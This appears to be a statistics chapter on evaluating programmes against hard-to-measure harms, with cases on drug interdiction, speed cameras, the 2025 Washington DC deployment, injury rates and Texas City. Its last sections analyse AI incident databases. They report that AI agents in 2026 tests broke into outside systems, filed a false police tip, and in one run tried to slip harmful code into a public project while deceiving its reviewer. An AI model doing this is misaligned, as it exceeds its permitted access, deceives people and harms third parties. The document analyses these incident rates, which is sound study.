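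A survey can ask children whether they still use a platform, including through a parent's or friend's account. It needs a comparable survey from before the ban, and children need to believe they won't lose their account by answering honestly. Children who hide their use cause an undercount, just as a reviewer who misses violations does. If 40% of children say they still use a banned platform, but only four in five users admit it, the real share is 50%.

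### Counting repeat attempts

Border guards can sometimes estimate the detection probability from their own arrest records. The share of arrests that are recaptures equals this probability if the guards return everyone they catch, everyone tries again until they succeed, and each person faces the same risk on every attempt.

Suppose everyone who is caught keeps trying until they get in, and guards make 1,000 arrests, 300 of them of people they had already caught. The detection probability is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.30. The other 700 arrests were of people caught for the first time, who are 30% of everyone who tried, so 700 ÷ 0.30 = 2,333 people tried and eventually got in.

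In practice, some people go home after an arrest. Whitley calls this "at-the-border deterrence" and warns that the method needs a separate estimate of it. If only a fraction of those caught try again, the share caught again equals that fraction multiplied by the detection probability. The same arrest records could therefore reflect either a high detection probability with few people trying again or a lower one with more people trying again.

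| Share who try again after an arrest | Detection probability | People who try | People who get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 2,333 | 2,333 |
| 80% | 0.375 | 1,867 | 1,667 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 933 | 333 |

An analyst who wrongly assumed that everyone tries again could overestimate successful entries sevenfold. The analyst could also misread the trend. If tougher penalties persuaded more people to give up, the share of recaptures would fall, and the analyst would conclude that the guards were catching fewer people.

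Differences between migrants cause the opposite error. Suppose 2,000 people keep trying to cross until they succeed. Half have an expert guide and a 10% chance of capture on each attempt, while the rest have no guide and a 50% chance. Most arrests will be of people without guides, so the method will estimate about 1,300 people instead of 2,000.

### Intelligence on cocaine shipments

Since the 1990s the US government has kept a list of known cocaine shipments between South America and the United States, including those it failed to stop. *Reliable drug war data* (McSweeney, 2020) describes how officials compile this list, the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, from sources that include informants, wiretaps, satellite images and radar. Every three months, representatives of US agencies and foreign partners meet to check the evidence for each suspected shipment and remove duplicates. Between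 fiscal years 2013 and 2018 they rejected 46% of the suspected shipments for lack of evidence.

The main user is Joint Interagency Task Force South, a military-led body that tracks smugglers at sea so that the Coast Guard and other agencies can arrest them. GAO's *Drug Control* (2019) gives the task force's results at each stage. "Targeted" means the task force sent a ship or aircraft to look for the smugglers, and "detected" means it found them.

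| Fiscal year | Known shipments | Targeted | Detected | Seized or disrupted | Stopped, as a share of detected | Stopped, as a share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,397 | 383 | 171 | 135 | 79% | 9.7% |
| 2016 | 4,575 | 1,186 | 451 | 322 | 71% | 7.0% |
| 2018 | 3,854 | 793 | 357 | 245 | 69% | 6.4% |

The task force judges itself by the share of detected shipments that it stopped, which was 69% in 2018. GAO accepts this as an outcome measure because it records what came of the task force's leads. It helps judge how well ships and police work together once they have detected a smuggler, but it leaves out the 3,497 known shipments that the task force never detected. The task force could also improve its score by pursuing only the easiest targets. GAO's summary wrongly describes the measure as the percentage of smuggling attempts disrupted, which was about 6%.

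The task force lost the most shipments before any search began. In 2018 it sent nothing to look for 3,061 of the 3,854 known shipments, so better intelligence would probably have achieved little without more ships and aircraft to act on it.

The database rarely covers cocaine hidden in container ships, and it records more smuggling where agencies are already looking, which its staff call the "spotlight effect". Known shipments nearly tripled between 2014 and 2018, but part of that increase may reflect better intelligence or changes in the rules for including a shipment. The fall from 9.7% to 6.4% is therefore weaker evidence of decline than it looks. When the Coast Guard adopted the database in 2009, its estimate of total cocaine traffic became more than 60% higher than under the old method. That change alone would have made a service that had been stopping 10% of the cocaine appear to stop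 about 6%.

McSweeney considers the database conservative, which seems reasonable for the number of shipments but more doubtful for the tonnages. The Coast Guard seized 224 tonnes in 2017, which it put at 8.2% of the cocaine moving by sea outside commercial shipping. That implies a flow of about 2,700 tonnes, but the UN estimated world production that year at only 1,976 tonnes. Old stocks might explain part of the difference, and the UN figure could be too low. But analysts estimate the weight of shipments that aren't seized from the capacity of the boat or plane, so they will overestimate the flow if smugglers often travel half empty.

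In September 2025 the task force announced that it had helped to stop a record 402.7 tonnes of cocaine. *Cocaine interdiction record broken, and the year isn't over!* (Varner, 2025) converts this to 334 million lethal doses but does not estimate the total flow, although the task force manages the cocaine section of the database. The record would be about 15% of the total if 2,700 tonnes were moving, but only about 7% if traffic had doubled to 5,400 tonnes.

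## Choosing the baseline

The task force's 402.7 tonnes of cocaine were a record only compared with its own earlier years. Any claim that a programme raised or lowered something depends on such a comparison, and analysts can often choose between several reasonable baselines that give very different answers.

### Four kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is an earlier period, such as last year or the average of several years. It works when the harm had been steady and would probably have stayed steady without the programme. If the harm was already falling, this baseline credits the programme with a fall that would have happened anyway.

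A continued trend avoids that mistake by extending the earlier rise or fall into the programme's first year. It works best when the harm has moved in one direction for many years and the causes are still present. Few trends last indefinitely, though, and in a short series one unusual year can change the slope of the trend.

A comparison group consists of places or people without the programme, observed over the same period. It accounts for events that nobody predicted, such as a recession or a new drug, as long as they affect both groups equally. Random selection makes equal effects likely, as it did for the California workplace inspections. Without random selection, analysts need a comparison group that has a similar history and that the programme does not affect.

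Analysts can also make a forecast before the programme begins. This suits programmes that cover a whole country or market, because they leave no comparison group. A forecast can account for trends, seasons and scheduled events, but not for unexpected changes.

### One year against several baselines

Suppose a city records 100, 104, 98 and 140 incidents in the four years before a programme and 105 in its first year.

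| Baseline | Value | Change to 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak year | 140 | −25% |
| Average of the last three years | 114 | −8% |
| Average of all four years | 110.5 | −5% |
| Average of the three years before the peak | 100.7 | +4% |

A trend line is even more sensitive to the peak. A straight line through all four years reaches 139 in the programme's first year, so 105 is 24% below the trend. A line through only the first three years reaches about 98, so 105 is 8% above it.

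The best choice depends on why incidents jumped to 140. Chance alone would rarely move a count that averages 100 outside the range from 80 to 120, so something probably happened that year. If the cause was a feud between gangs, and the feud had already ended, incidents would have returned to about 100 anyway and the programme achieved little. If the cause was a new drug that was there to stay, 140 is the better baseline and the programme may have prevented about 35 incidents. The analyst can't tell which from the five numbers alone, and has to find out what happened in the fourth year.

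### Speed cameras and regression to the mean

Governments tend to start programmes after bad years and in bad places. British authorities often installed speed cameras where crashes had been unusually frequent. A road's crash count over a few years reflects both how dangerous the road is and how unlucky its drivers were. The roads with the highest counts tend to be dangerous ones that also had bad luck, and the bad luck usually doesn't last. Crashes there will probably fall even if nobody installs a camera, which is an example of regression to the mean.

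Imagine 1,000 equally dangerous junctions that average six crashes every three years. By chance, about 84 of them will have ten or more crashes in a given three years, with an average of almost 11. Over the next three years, the same 84 junctions will average six. An authority that put cameras at all 84 after the first three years could report a 45% fall in crashes even if the cameras did nothing.

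One solution is to use different years for choosing the site and setting the baseline. Transport Scotland recommends counting crashes over the three years after the decision to install a camera, because luck in those years cannot have influenced the decision. It adds that this rarely happens, which is unsurprising because an authority that considers a road dangerous will not want to wait three years.

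The usual alternative is the empirical Bayes method, which combines the site's own count with the number expected at similar sites:

baseline = w × expected + (1 − w) × observed

The expected number comes from a statistical model based on features such as traffic flow, road length and design. Suppose a site had 12 crashes, similar sites would be expected to have 6, and w is 1/3:

(1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 12) = 10

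If the site has 8 crashes after the camera goes in, crashes have fallen by 20% from a baseline of 10, or by 33% from the original 12.

The weight w depends on how much the underlying danger varies between similar sites. In the standard version of the method, w equals the expected number divided by the sum of that number and the variance in underlying danger. A variance of 12 gives 6 ÷ (6 + 12) = 1/3. If similar sites were more alike, with a variance of only 3, w would be 2/3, the baseline would be 8, and the same camera would appear to have had no effect. An inaccurate model of similar sites can therefore produce a wrong estimate of the camera's effect.

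Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) used empirical Bayes to evaluate mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York, with data from the five years before and after each camera's deployment. After correcting for regression to the mean and the general trend, it estimated that the cameras had reduced casualties by 36%. An RAC Foundation analysis of nine other areas, described in Road Safety GB's *Deaths and serious injuries down a quarter near speed cameras*, made the same two corrections and found a smaller average reduction of 15% in injury collisions. Both corrected estimates suggest that cameras prevent crashes, although the size of the effect varies widely between studies.

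The RAC Foundation analysis also identified 21 camera sites where collisions seemed to have risen enough to justify an investigation. Regression to the mean applies to these sites too. Some of them will have had bad luck after the cameras arrived, so crashes would probably fall after the cameras were removed, and people could credit the removal.

A camera can also reduce crashes on a road by sending traffic elsewhere. If a fifth of drivers switch to another route, a 20% fall in crashes on the original road may leave everyone's risk unchanged. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) therefore estimated the effects of lower speeds and lower traffic separately in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?*

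### Building a forecast or a synthetic control

A forecast starts with a model fitted to data from before the programme. For the city with 105 incidents, the simplest model predicts the average of the four earlier years, 110.5. This forecast is uncertain because four years give only a rough estimate of the long-run average, and because a single year would differ from that average even if analysts knew it exactly. If the years vary independently around a steady level, the standard formula gives a 95% range of about 40 to 181 incidents.

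The forecast serves as the counterfactual, so its whole range carries over to the estimated effect. The programme could have done anything from preventing 76 incidents to causing 65. Leaving out the peak year narrows the forecast to between 85 and 116, but the same method applied a year earlier would have given exactly that range for the peak year, which had 140 incidents.

Real forecasts usually use weekly or monthly data, which also let the model estimate seasonal patterns. The extra data points make the forecast more precise, but by less than they would if each were independent, because a bad week often follows another bad week.

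Analysts build a synthetic control, like the one Hall and colleagues used for Oregon, by weighting untreated places so that their combination matches the treated place as closely as possible before the programme. They then compare the two after the programme starts. In this invented example, a town starts a burglary programme in the fourth year.

| Burglaries | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Programme year |
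|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the programme | 70 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Town A | 100 | 96 | 84 | 90 |
| Town B | 50 | 56 | 54 | 60 |
| 40% of A plus 60% of B | 70 | 72 | 66 | 72 |

Neither A nor B resembles the treated town, but the mix matches it exactly for three years. The mix had 72 burglaries in the programme year, so the estimated effect is nine fewer burglaries, or 12.5%. A comparison with the previous year would have shown only three fewer.

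To judge the uncertainty, analysts can pretend that each untreated town had the programme and repeat the calculation. If they do this for 20 towns and find gaps of nine or more in six of them, a gap of nine in the treated town is unremarkable. A close match before the programme is weaker evidence than it looks when the series is short. With three years of data and dozens of towns to choose from, some mix of them will nearly always fit.

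### The federal deployment in Washington

On 11 August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, DC, took temporary control of the city's police and sent in federal agents and about 2,000 National Guard troops. The White House's *One Year Later, President Trump Has Delivered on Making D.C. Safe Again* (2026) reports over 16,000 arrests and nearly 2,000 illegal firearms seized, and credits the operation with a steep fall in crime.

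The arrest total needs its own baseline because the task force includes local agencies, and local police had already been making more arrests. Battistin, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Washington, D.C.'s crime decline and its lessons for American policing* that police arrests in 2025 were about 40% above their earlier average, and that the trend did not change when the troops arrived. Some of the 16,000 people would probably have been arrested anyway.

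Four days before the deployment, Axios' *Trump's federal crackdown in D.C. ramps up* (2025) reported that crime was down for the second year in a row. The D.C. Mayor's Office's *Statement From Mayor Bowser*, issued a year later, put crime 20% below the previous year, 26% below 2024 and 40% below 2023. If all three figures cover the same months, crime had already fallen about a quarter from its 2023 level before the latest year began.

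The size of the fall in Washington, DC's homicides depends on the baseline. SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* gives the Justice Department's totals as 274 in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025, so the 2025 total is 53% lower than in 2023 and 32% lower than in 2024. Battistin and colleagues cite a 21% national fall in homicides between 2024 and 2025.

| Baseline for 2025 | Homicides | Actual total of 128 compared with it |
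|---|---|---|
| The 2023 peak | 274 | −53% |
| 2024 | 187 | −32% |
| 2024, reduced by the national fall | 148 | −13% |
| 2024, reduced by Washington's own fall of the year before | 128 | 0% |

Homicides fell by 32% in 2024, before the deployment, and by 32% again in 2025, so the 53% fall since the peak doesn't measure what the troops achieved. The deployment may still have had an effect, because the decline might have slowed without it and the troops were present for less than five months of 2025.

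### The dispute over crime recording

The administration argued that the earlier fall in crime was partly false. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), written by the committee's Republican staff, quotes police commanders who said their chief, Pamela Smith, had pressed them to classify crimes as lesser offences. One commander described a shooting in which nobody was hit. He considered it an assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the public crime figures, but his superiors told him to record it as endangerment with a firearm, which does not.

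Smith denied wrongdoing and resigned. Lybrand (2026), in *13 DC police officers placed on leave*, reports that the department later put 13 officers on leave after an internal investigation. The committee's Democrats replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* that every commander had also testified to a sustained decrease in crime. Both accounts could be true, since the department could have exaggerated a real decrease.

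The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (July 2026) describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls in the recording system between 2015 and 2025. In about 2013, the police had disbanded the independent unit that checked classifications, and they never replaced it. The inspector general did not test whether past figures were accurate. According to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026), the report did not indicate fraud, and neither the House committee nor the US attorney found grounds for criminal charges.

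The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, told reporters that crime had fallen more steeply in 2025 than the police figures showed, because the department had understated its earlier numbers (Washington Times, 2026). She would be right if the police recorded crime more accurately after the deployment than before. Suppose there were 1,000 assaults before and 900 after, and the police left 20% out of the public figures before the deployment but none after it. The figures would show a rise from 800 to 900, although assaults had fallen by 10%.

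| Police practice | Recorded before | Recorded after | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out 20% throughout | 800 | 720 | −10% |
| Leave out 20% before, none after | 800 | 900 | +12.5% |
| Leave out none before, 20% after | 1,000 | 720 | −28% |

Understating crime at a constant rate does not affect the percentage change. If the practice began under Smith and scrutiny ended it in 2025, the figures would exaggerate the fall before the deployment and understate any fall after it. Homicides are much harder to reclassify, so their decline from 2023 is good evidence that at least part of the earlier fall was real.

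Even homicide totals depend on the counting rules. The inspector general found 126 homicides for 2025 in the police department's system and 116 in the FBI's, and considered both correct. The two systems use different definitions and dates, among other things. Someone who compared the police figure for one year with the FBI figure for the next could report an 8% fall when nothing had changed.

### What the later evaluations found

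Battistin and colleagues compared each city block with its own 2022–2024 average for the same week of the year, which removes seasonal patterns. Crime was already below that average in early 2025, and after the deployment it fell by a further 24%. They describe this as a fall in property crime, although they calculated it from all crime. The difference is probably small because most reported crimes are thefts. They found no measurable effect on violent crime.

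Their analysis has no comparison group outside Washington, so a region-wide change that August would look like an effect of the deployment. They also attribute the result to the National Guard, but federal agents arrived in the same week, so the data can't separate the effects of the two groups. In PBS's *The effectiveness and cost of the National Guard deployment in D.C*, the White House responded to the finding on violent crime by pointing to the work of federal officers.

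Gonzalez (2026), in *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?*, used a stronger design. He compared 25 police areas in Washington where journalists had located federal personnel with 274 areas in neighbouring counties and cities. He then subtracted the difference that usually appeared between the two groups at the same time of year:

effect = (Washington's change in 2025 − neighbours' change in 2025) − (the same difference in earlier years)

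If crime after 11 August fell by 15 incidents in Washington and 5 in the neighbouring areas, the first difference would be −10. If Washington usually did one incident better than its neighbours at that time of year, the effect would be −9.

Gonzalez estimates that the deployment reduced robberies by about 5 a week, car thefts by 20 and other thefts by 44. He found no detectable effect on homicides or burglaries. Assaults with a dangerous weapon rose by about 3 a week, but the increase was not statistically significant when he used a synthetic control method. He valued the reduction in robberies and thefts over 30 days at $6.45 million, compared with a Guard cost of about $90 million.

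Better recording could explain some of the rise in assaults, because police under investigation might have stopped downgrading them. But the rise was entirely in assaults without firearms, and the downgraded case the commander described was a shooting.

Some of the fall in theft may have come from lower exposure. Restaurant reservations, public transport use and taxi trips all declined after the deployment, so there were probably fewer people on the streets to rob. Gonzalez could not separate this effect from deterrence.

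The result depended heavily on the comparison group. When Gonzalez compared the patrolled areas with other parts of Washington, he found no clear effect on any crime. He thinks the patrols also reduced crime in nearby areas, and car thefts did fall there. If so, a comparison with the rest of the city would understate the patrols' effect, whereas displacement of crime into nearby areas would lead it to overstate the effect.

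The two evaluations have similar results for property crime and homicide but different results for robbery, which may be partly because they treat 2023 differently. Robberies surged in Washington that summer. Battistin and colleagues kept 2023 in their baseline, which raised the normal level for summer weeks and made the summer of 2025 look unusually safe before the troops arrived, and this could hide a later fall. Gonzalez left 2023 out because neighbouring areas had no such surge.

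The two studies also conflict on gunfire. Battistin and colleagues found that the city's acoustic sensors detected about 45% fewer gunshots after the deployment, and took this as evidence that the fall in recorded crime was real. Gonzalez found that the same sensor network detected more gunshots, while hospital visits for gunshot wounds did not rise. Until someone explains the difference, the sensor data are weak evidence for either account. Emergency calls stayed lower than in 2024, which fits a real fall in crime, but people may have gone out less or been less willing to call while federal agents were on patrol.

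Gonzalez's comparison with neighbouring areas is the best available estimate of the deployment's effect. It suggests that the deployment modestly reduced theft and robbery, but provides no evidence that it caused the large fall in homicides.

### Recording the baseline in advance

Leaving out 2023 and keeping it were both reasonable. Analysts of the deployment also had to choose whether to compare against neighbouring cities or other parts of Washington, and whether to use counts or rates per resident. The falls in theft and car theft were statistically significant in Gonzalez's counts but not in his rates. An analyst who tries every combination can usually find one that favours the programme and another that counts against it.

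Publishing many versions of an analysis, as Gonzalez did, lets readers see how much the choices matter. Recording the choices before the results arrive is better, because nobody yet knows which ones will favour a particular conclusion. The record should name the outcome, the data source, the earlier years, the comparison areas and the period over which the analyst will look for an effect. For a forecast, it should also give the range of results expected without the programme.

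The Washington deployment came without warning, but an analyst could still have published a forecast on 11 August using data up to the day before. The record should include a copy of those data, because police revise old reports, which could change the baseline.

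## Judging programmes against rare, severe harms

Baselines and comparison groups work only when there are enough events to compare. If a refinery has never exploded, another year without an explosion provides very little evidence of whether a new safety programme works.

Suppose a type of disaster happens once in ten years on average, and a new inspection regime halves the risk. The chance of a decade without a disaster is about 61% with the regime and 37% without it. A disaster-free decade is therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the inspections work as if they do nothing, so even ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that they work.

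### The rule of three

A run of trials without a failure does set a limit on how common failures can be. If each trial has the same probability of failure, p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

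When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, so the record is compatible with 3,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate may well be much lower, but 1,000 runs aren't enough to show that. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

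The bound applies to future use only if future use resembles the trials. A tester may give an AI system short tasks, while customers give it long ones with more opportunities to go wrong. Some users may also try to make it fail, and a random sample of ordinary tasks would rarely include such attempts.

Repeating the same test can also make the upper bound look lower than it is. Suppose the 1,000 runs were ten tasks repeated 100 times each, and the system either always or never fails at a given task. The tester then has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 26%. The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

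### Chance in injury rates

Even where harm is fairly common, a single organisation may have too few cases to judge its own safety. American companies usually report a total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which counts work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work:

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) uses two imaginary companies to illustrate the role of chance.

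| | Incidents | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| Company C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

If Companies B and C were equally dangerous, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of Company B having seven or more of the 31 incidents. A client who chose Company C because these figures make it look almost twice as safe might only be rewarding luck.

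Hallowell and colleagues used 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies to test whether past total recordable incident rates (TRIR) predicted later ones. They concluded that TRIR is 96% to 98% random, meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data.

The exact percentage deserves little weight, because chance matters more at smaller companies. A firm that expects four injuries a year will typically be off by two, or 50%, while one that expects 400 will typically be off by 20, or 5%. The paper also reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would have required about 109 million full-time employees at ten companies, so a figure in the billions would be more plausible.

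Hallowell and colleagues also advise against using TRIR to measure the effect of safety programmes. This is good advice for one company comparing this year with last year, but it is too strong as a general rule. The California study of random inspections detected a 9% fall in injuries by combining data from 818 workplaces.

Their most important finding for severe harms is that TRIR had no detectable association with deaths. Many safety managers had assumed the two were linked since H. W. Heinrich's work in the 1930s, which held that minor and major accidents share the same causes and occur in fixed ratios, so that fewer minor injuries should mean fewer deaths.

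Other evidence is more favourable to Heinrich. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) followed more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with a higher number of minor incidents were more likely to have a death later. Hallowell and colleagues could easily have missed a modest association, because ten construction companies would have few deaths between them. But a tendency across thousands of mines is a poor guide to whether a particular site is about to have a disaster.

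### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and caught fire. In 2004 the refinery recorded one of the lowest injury rates in its history, even though three workers died there that year.

BP set up an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances contained, and that this had significantly hindered the company's understanding of its risks.

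The injury rate was a bad proxy for the risk of an explosion because most recordable injuries come from falls, strains and cuts. Handrails and protective gloves reduce these injuries but don't affect whether a tower overflows. A manager could substantially cut the injury rate, and so improve the reported safety record, while increasing the risk of an explosion by postponing repairs to the instruments that measure the level in the tower.

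Texas City shows that a refinery can have a low injury rate and a high risk of disaster, so a low injury rate alone is not enough to reassure a regulator about explosions. The case can't show how often this combination occurs, because it is only one refinery and people study it because it exploded.

### Leading indicators and near misses

The Baker panel wanted BP to track leading indicators, which measure conditions that come before an accident, such as the number of overdue tests on safety valves. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a gas leak that fails to ignite. Overdue tests and near misses are both more common than disasters, so counting them provides usable numbers much sooner.

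The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, documented eight serious incidents involving the same vent system at Texas City between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. Those six near misses were much better evidence about the danger than the absence of an explosion, but the company did not investigate most of the eight incidents.

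But hindsight makes near misses look more predictive than they are. Investigators look harder for warnings, such as leaks, at a refinery that exploded than anyone does at refineries that had similar leaks and never exploded. A fair test would be to record near misses at many sites and then check which sites later have accidents.

Some research on leading indicators has a further weakness, because it tested them by checking whether they predicted TRIR. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that some of them did this in earlier papers. If TRIR is mostly noise for one company and does not track deaths, an indicator that predicts it may be useless for predicting a fatal accident. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, from the industry-funded research group behind the 2020 paper, lists newer measures such as high-energy control assessments, which check whether hazards powerful enough to kill someone have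 working protection. Such checks are a good reason to move away from counting cuts because they are closer to the causes of fatal accidents, but evidence that they predict deaths would be a better reason.

Near-miss reports may rise even as a plant becomes safer. Suppose a plant has 200 near misses a year and employees report 10% of them, giving 20 reports. Managers then promise not to punish anyone who reports a mistake. The next year, near misses fall to 150, but employees report 40% of them, so reports triple to 60. A manager who had promised to cut the number of reports would have a strong incentive to discourage reporting.

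Automatic records help to distinguish a rise in incidents from better reporting. If a sensor logs every time a safety valve opens, the count does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. When reports rise and the sensor count stays level, better reporting is the more likely cause.

### How AI incident databases collect cases

Databases of AI incidents have the same problem as near-miss reports, and they depend on more people. An event normally enters a database only if somebody notices it, somebody discloses it, and a journalist or researcher writes about it. A change at any of these steps can alter the total.

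The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify the events they describe. One of its records, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organisations between April and July but is dated 1 September. The monitor also classified the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were trying to break into computers. Automatic collection can process far more articles than human editors could, but it also makes errors like this one.

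The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from the public. Human editors review them and group articles about the same event. This should reduce duplicates and mistakes, but the number of incidents recorded also depends on how many people submit cases and how much time the editors have.

Security companies keep narrower lists. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's list of cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The list had 59 publicly reported cases by 30 October 2026, and the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

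The true median is probably longer, because slower disclosures from recent months are still missing. A case from September, for example, could be on the list by 30 October only if someone disclosed it within two months. The most recent months will also appear to have had fewer cases than they did.

None of these sources records how many times people used AI systems without an incident, so their totals can't be turned into harm rates. News coverage alone can't show how much people used these systems or what share of incidents became public.

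### When the 2026 incidents happened and when they became public

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a test its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Similar disclosures followed for months. The table shows when the events happened and when they became public. Most of the dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

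| Event | First happened | Disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | 9 September | About 8 months |
| Other Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| Agents of uncertain origin try to enter a Canadian government website | 28 May | 28 September | 123 days |
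| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | Mid-July | 21 July | About a week |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false tip to a police website | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
| Agents act against outsiders during a UK government test | 25 July | 4 August | 10 days |

All eight events were disclosed within 12 weeks, starting on 21 July. They occurred between January and July, and all but the UK case began before OpenAI's announcement. Agents may still have become more likely to do this as they grew more capable, but the cluster of announcements in late summer is poor evidence for it.

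Much of the wave came from people starting to look for incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. It examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so a count based on victims' reports would probably have missed them.

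The first search also missed the January incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

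That larger search makes a fifth serious case in those transcripts less likely, but it also shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, roughly 2,500 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. The lower rate is misleading because a model can't enter an outside system from a test that has no connection to one, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

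Companies can also raise the count by reporting milder events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, including the false police tip, that the company considers significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. Publishing such cases is useful, but a database that adds them to the break-ins will show a rise even if agents behave as before.

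Several of the cases share a cause. An outside contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models entered other organisations' systems. A spokesperson for Irregular told the Associated Press that the Meta case involved a problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The three companies' announcements are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than three unrelated failures would be. There is also no settled way to count incidents. The events that Anthropic reported in July took place in six test runs, which the company counts as three incidents and the OECD's monitor lists as one record.

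Public totals depend heavily on voluntary disclosure. Google confirmed its case only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that the Indian government's cybersecurity agency learned from several AI companies that their agents had read confidential records. The affected organisations had not detected this. If companies that disclose incidents attract more criticism than those that stay silent, the number of public cases could fall while break-ins increase.

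### Ten runs out of 122

The UK case is the easiest to express as a rate because the testers reported how many runs they made. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive the person responsible for approving the code, who rejected it.

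The rate is 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. It counts runs rather than the 19 actions because several actions came from the same run and most were part of one continuous effort by a single agent. AISI attributes two of the actions to one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine runs must have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
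|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on AISI having used Mythos 5 for about a third of the runs. If AISI had used it for every run, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of about 21%. The other five models had no failures, but this is weak evidence about each one. If the models split the 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

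All these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume independent runs. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one run's misconduct made misconduct in other runs more likely.

The test conditions also limit what the rate can show. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error, so the error can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

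The result therefore shows that these models can act against real people without being told to, and that Mythos 5 did so fairly often on this challenge. It does not measure the rate for ordinary customers, who use the models with filters and rarely ask for a break-in. That rate is probably much lower, but the number of uses is much higher. If the rate were 10,000 times lower, ten million runs would still produce about 80 cases.

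Later tests started closer to the misconduct. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the worst case from a chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This does not conflict with the 21% of runs in the original test, because the two figures answer different questions:

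chance of attack by this route = chance of reaching the chosen point × chance of attacking from there

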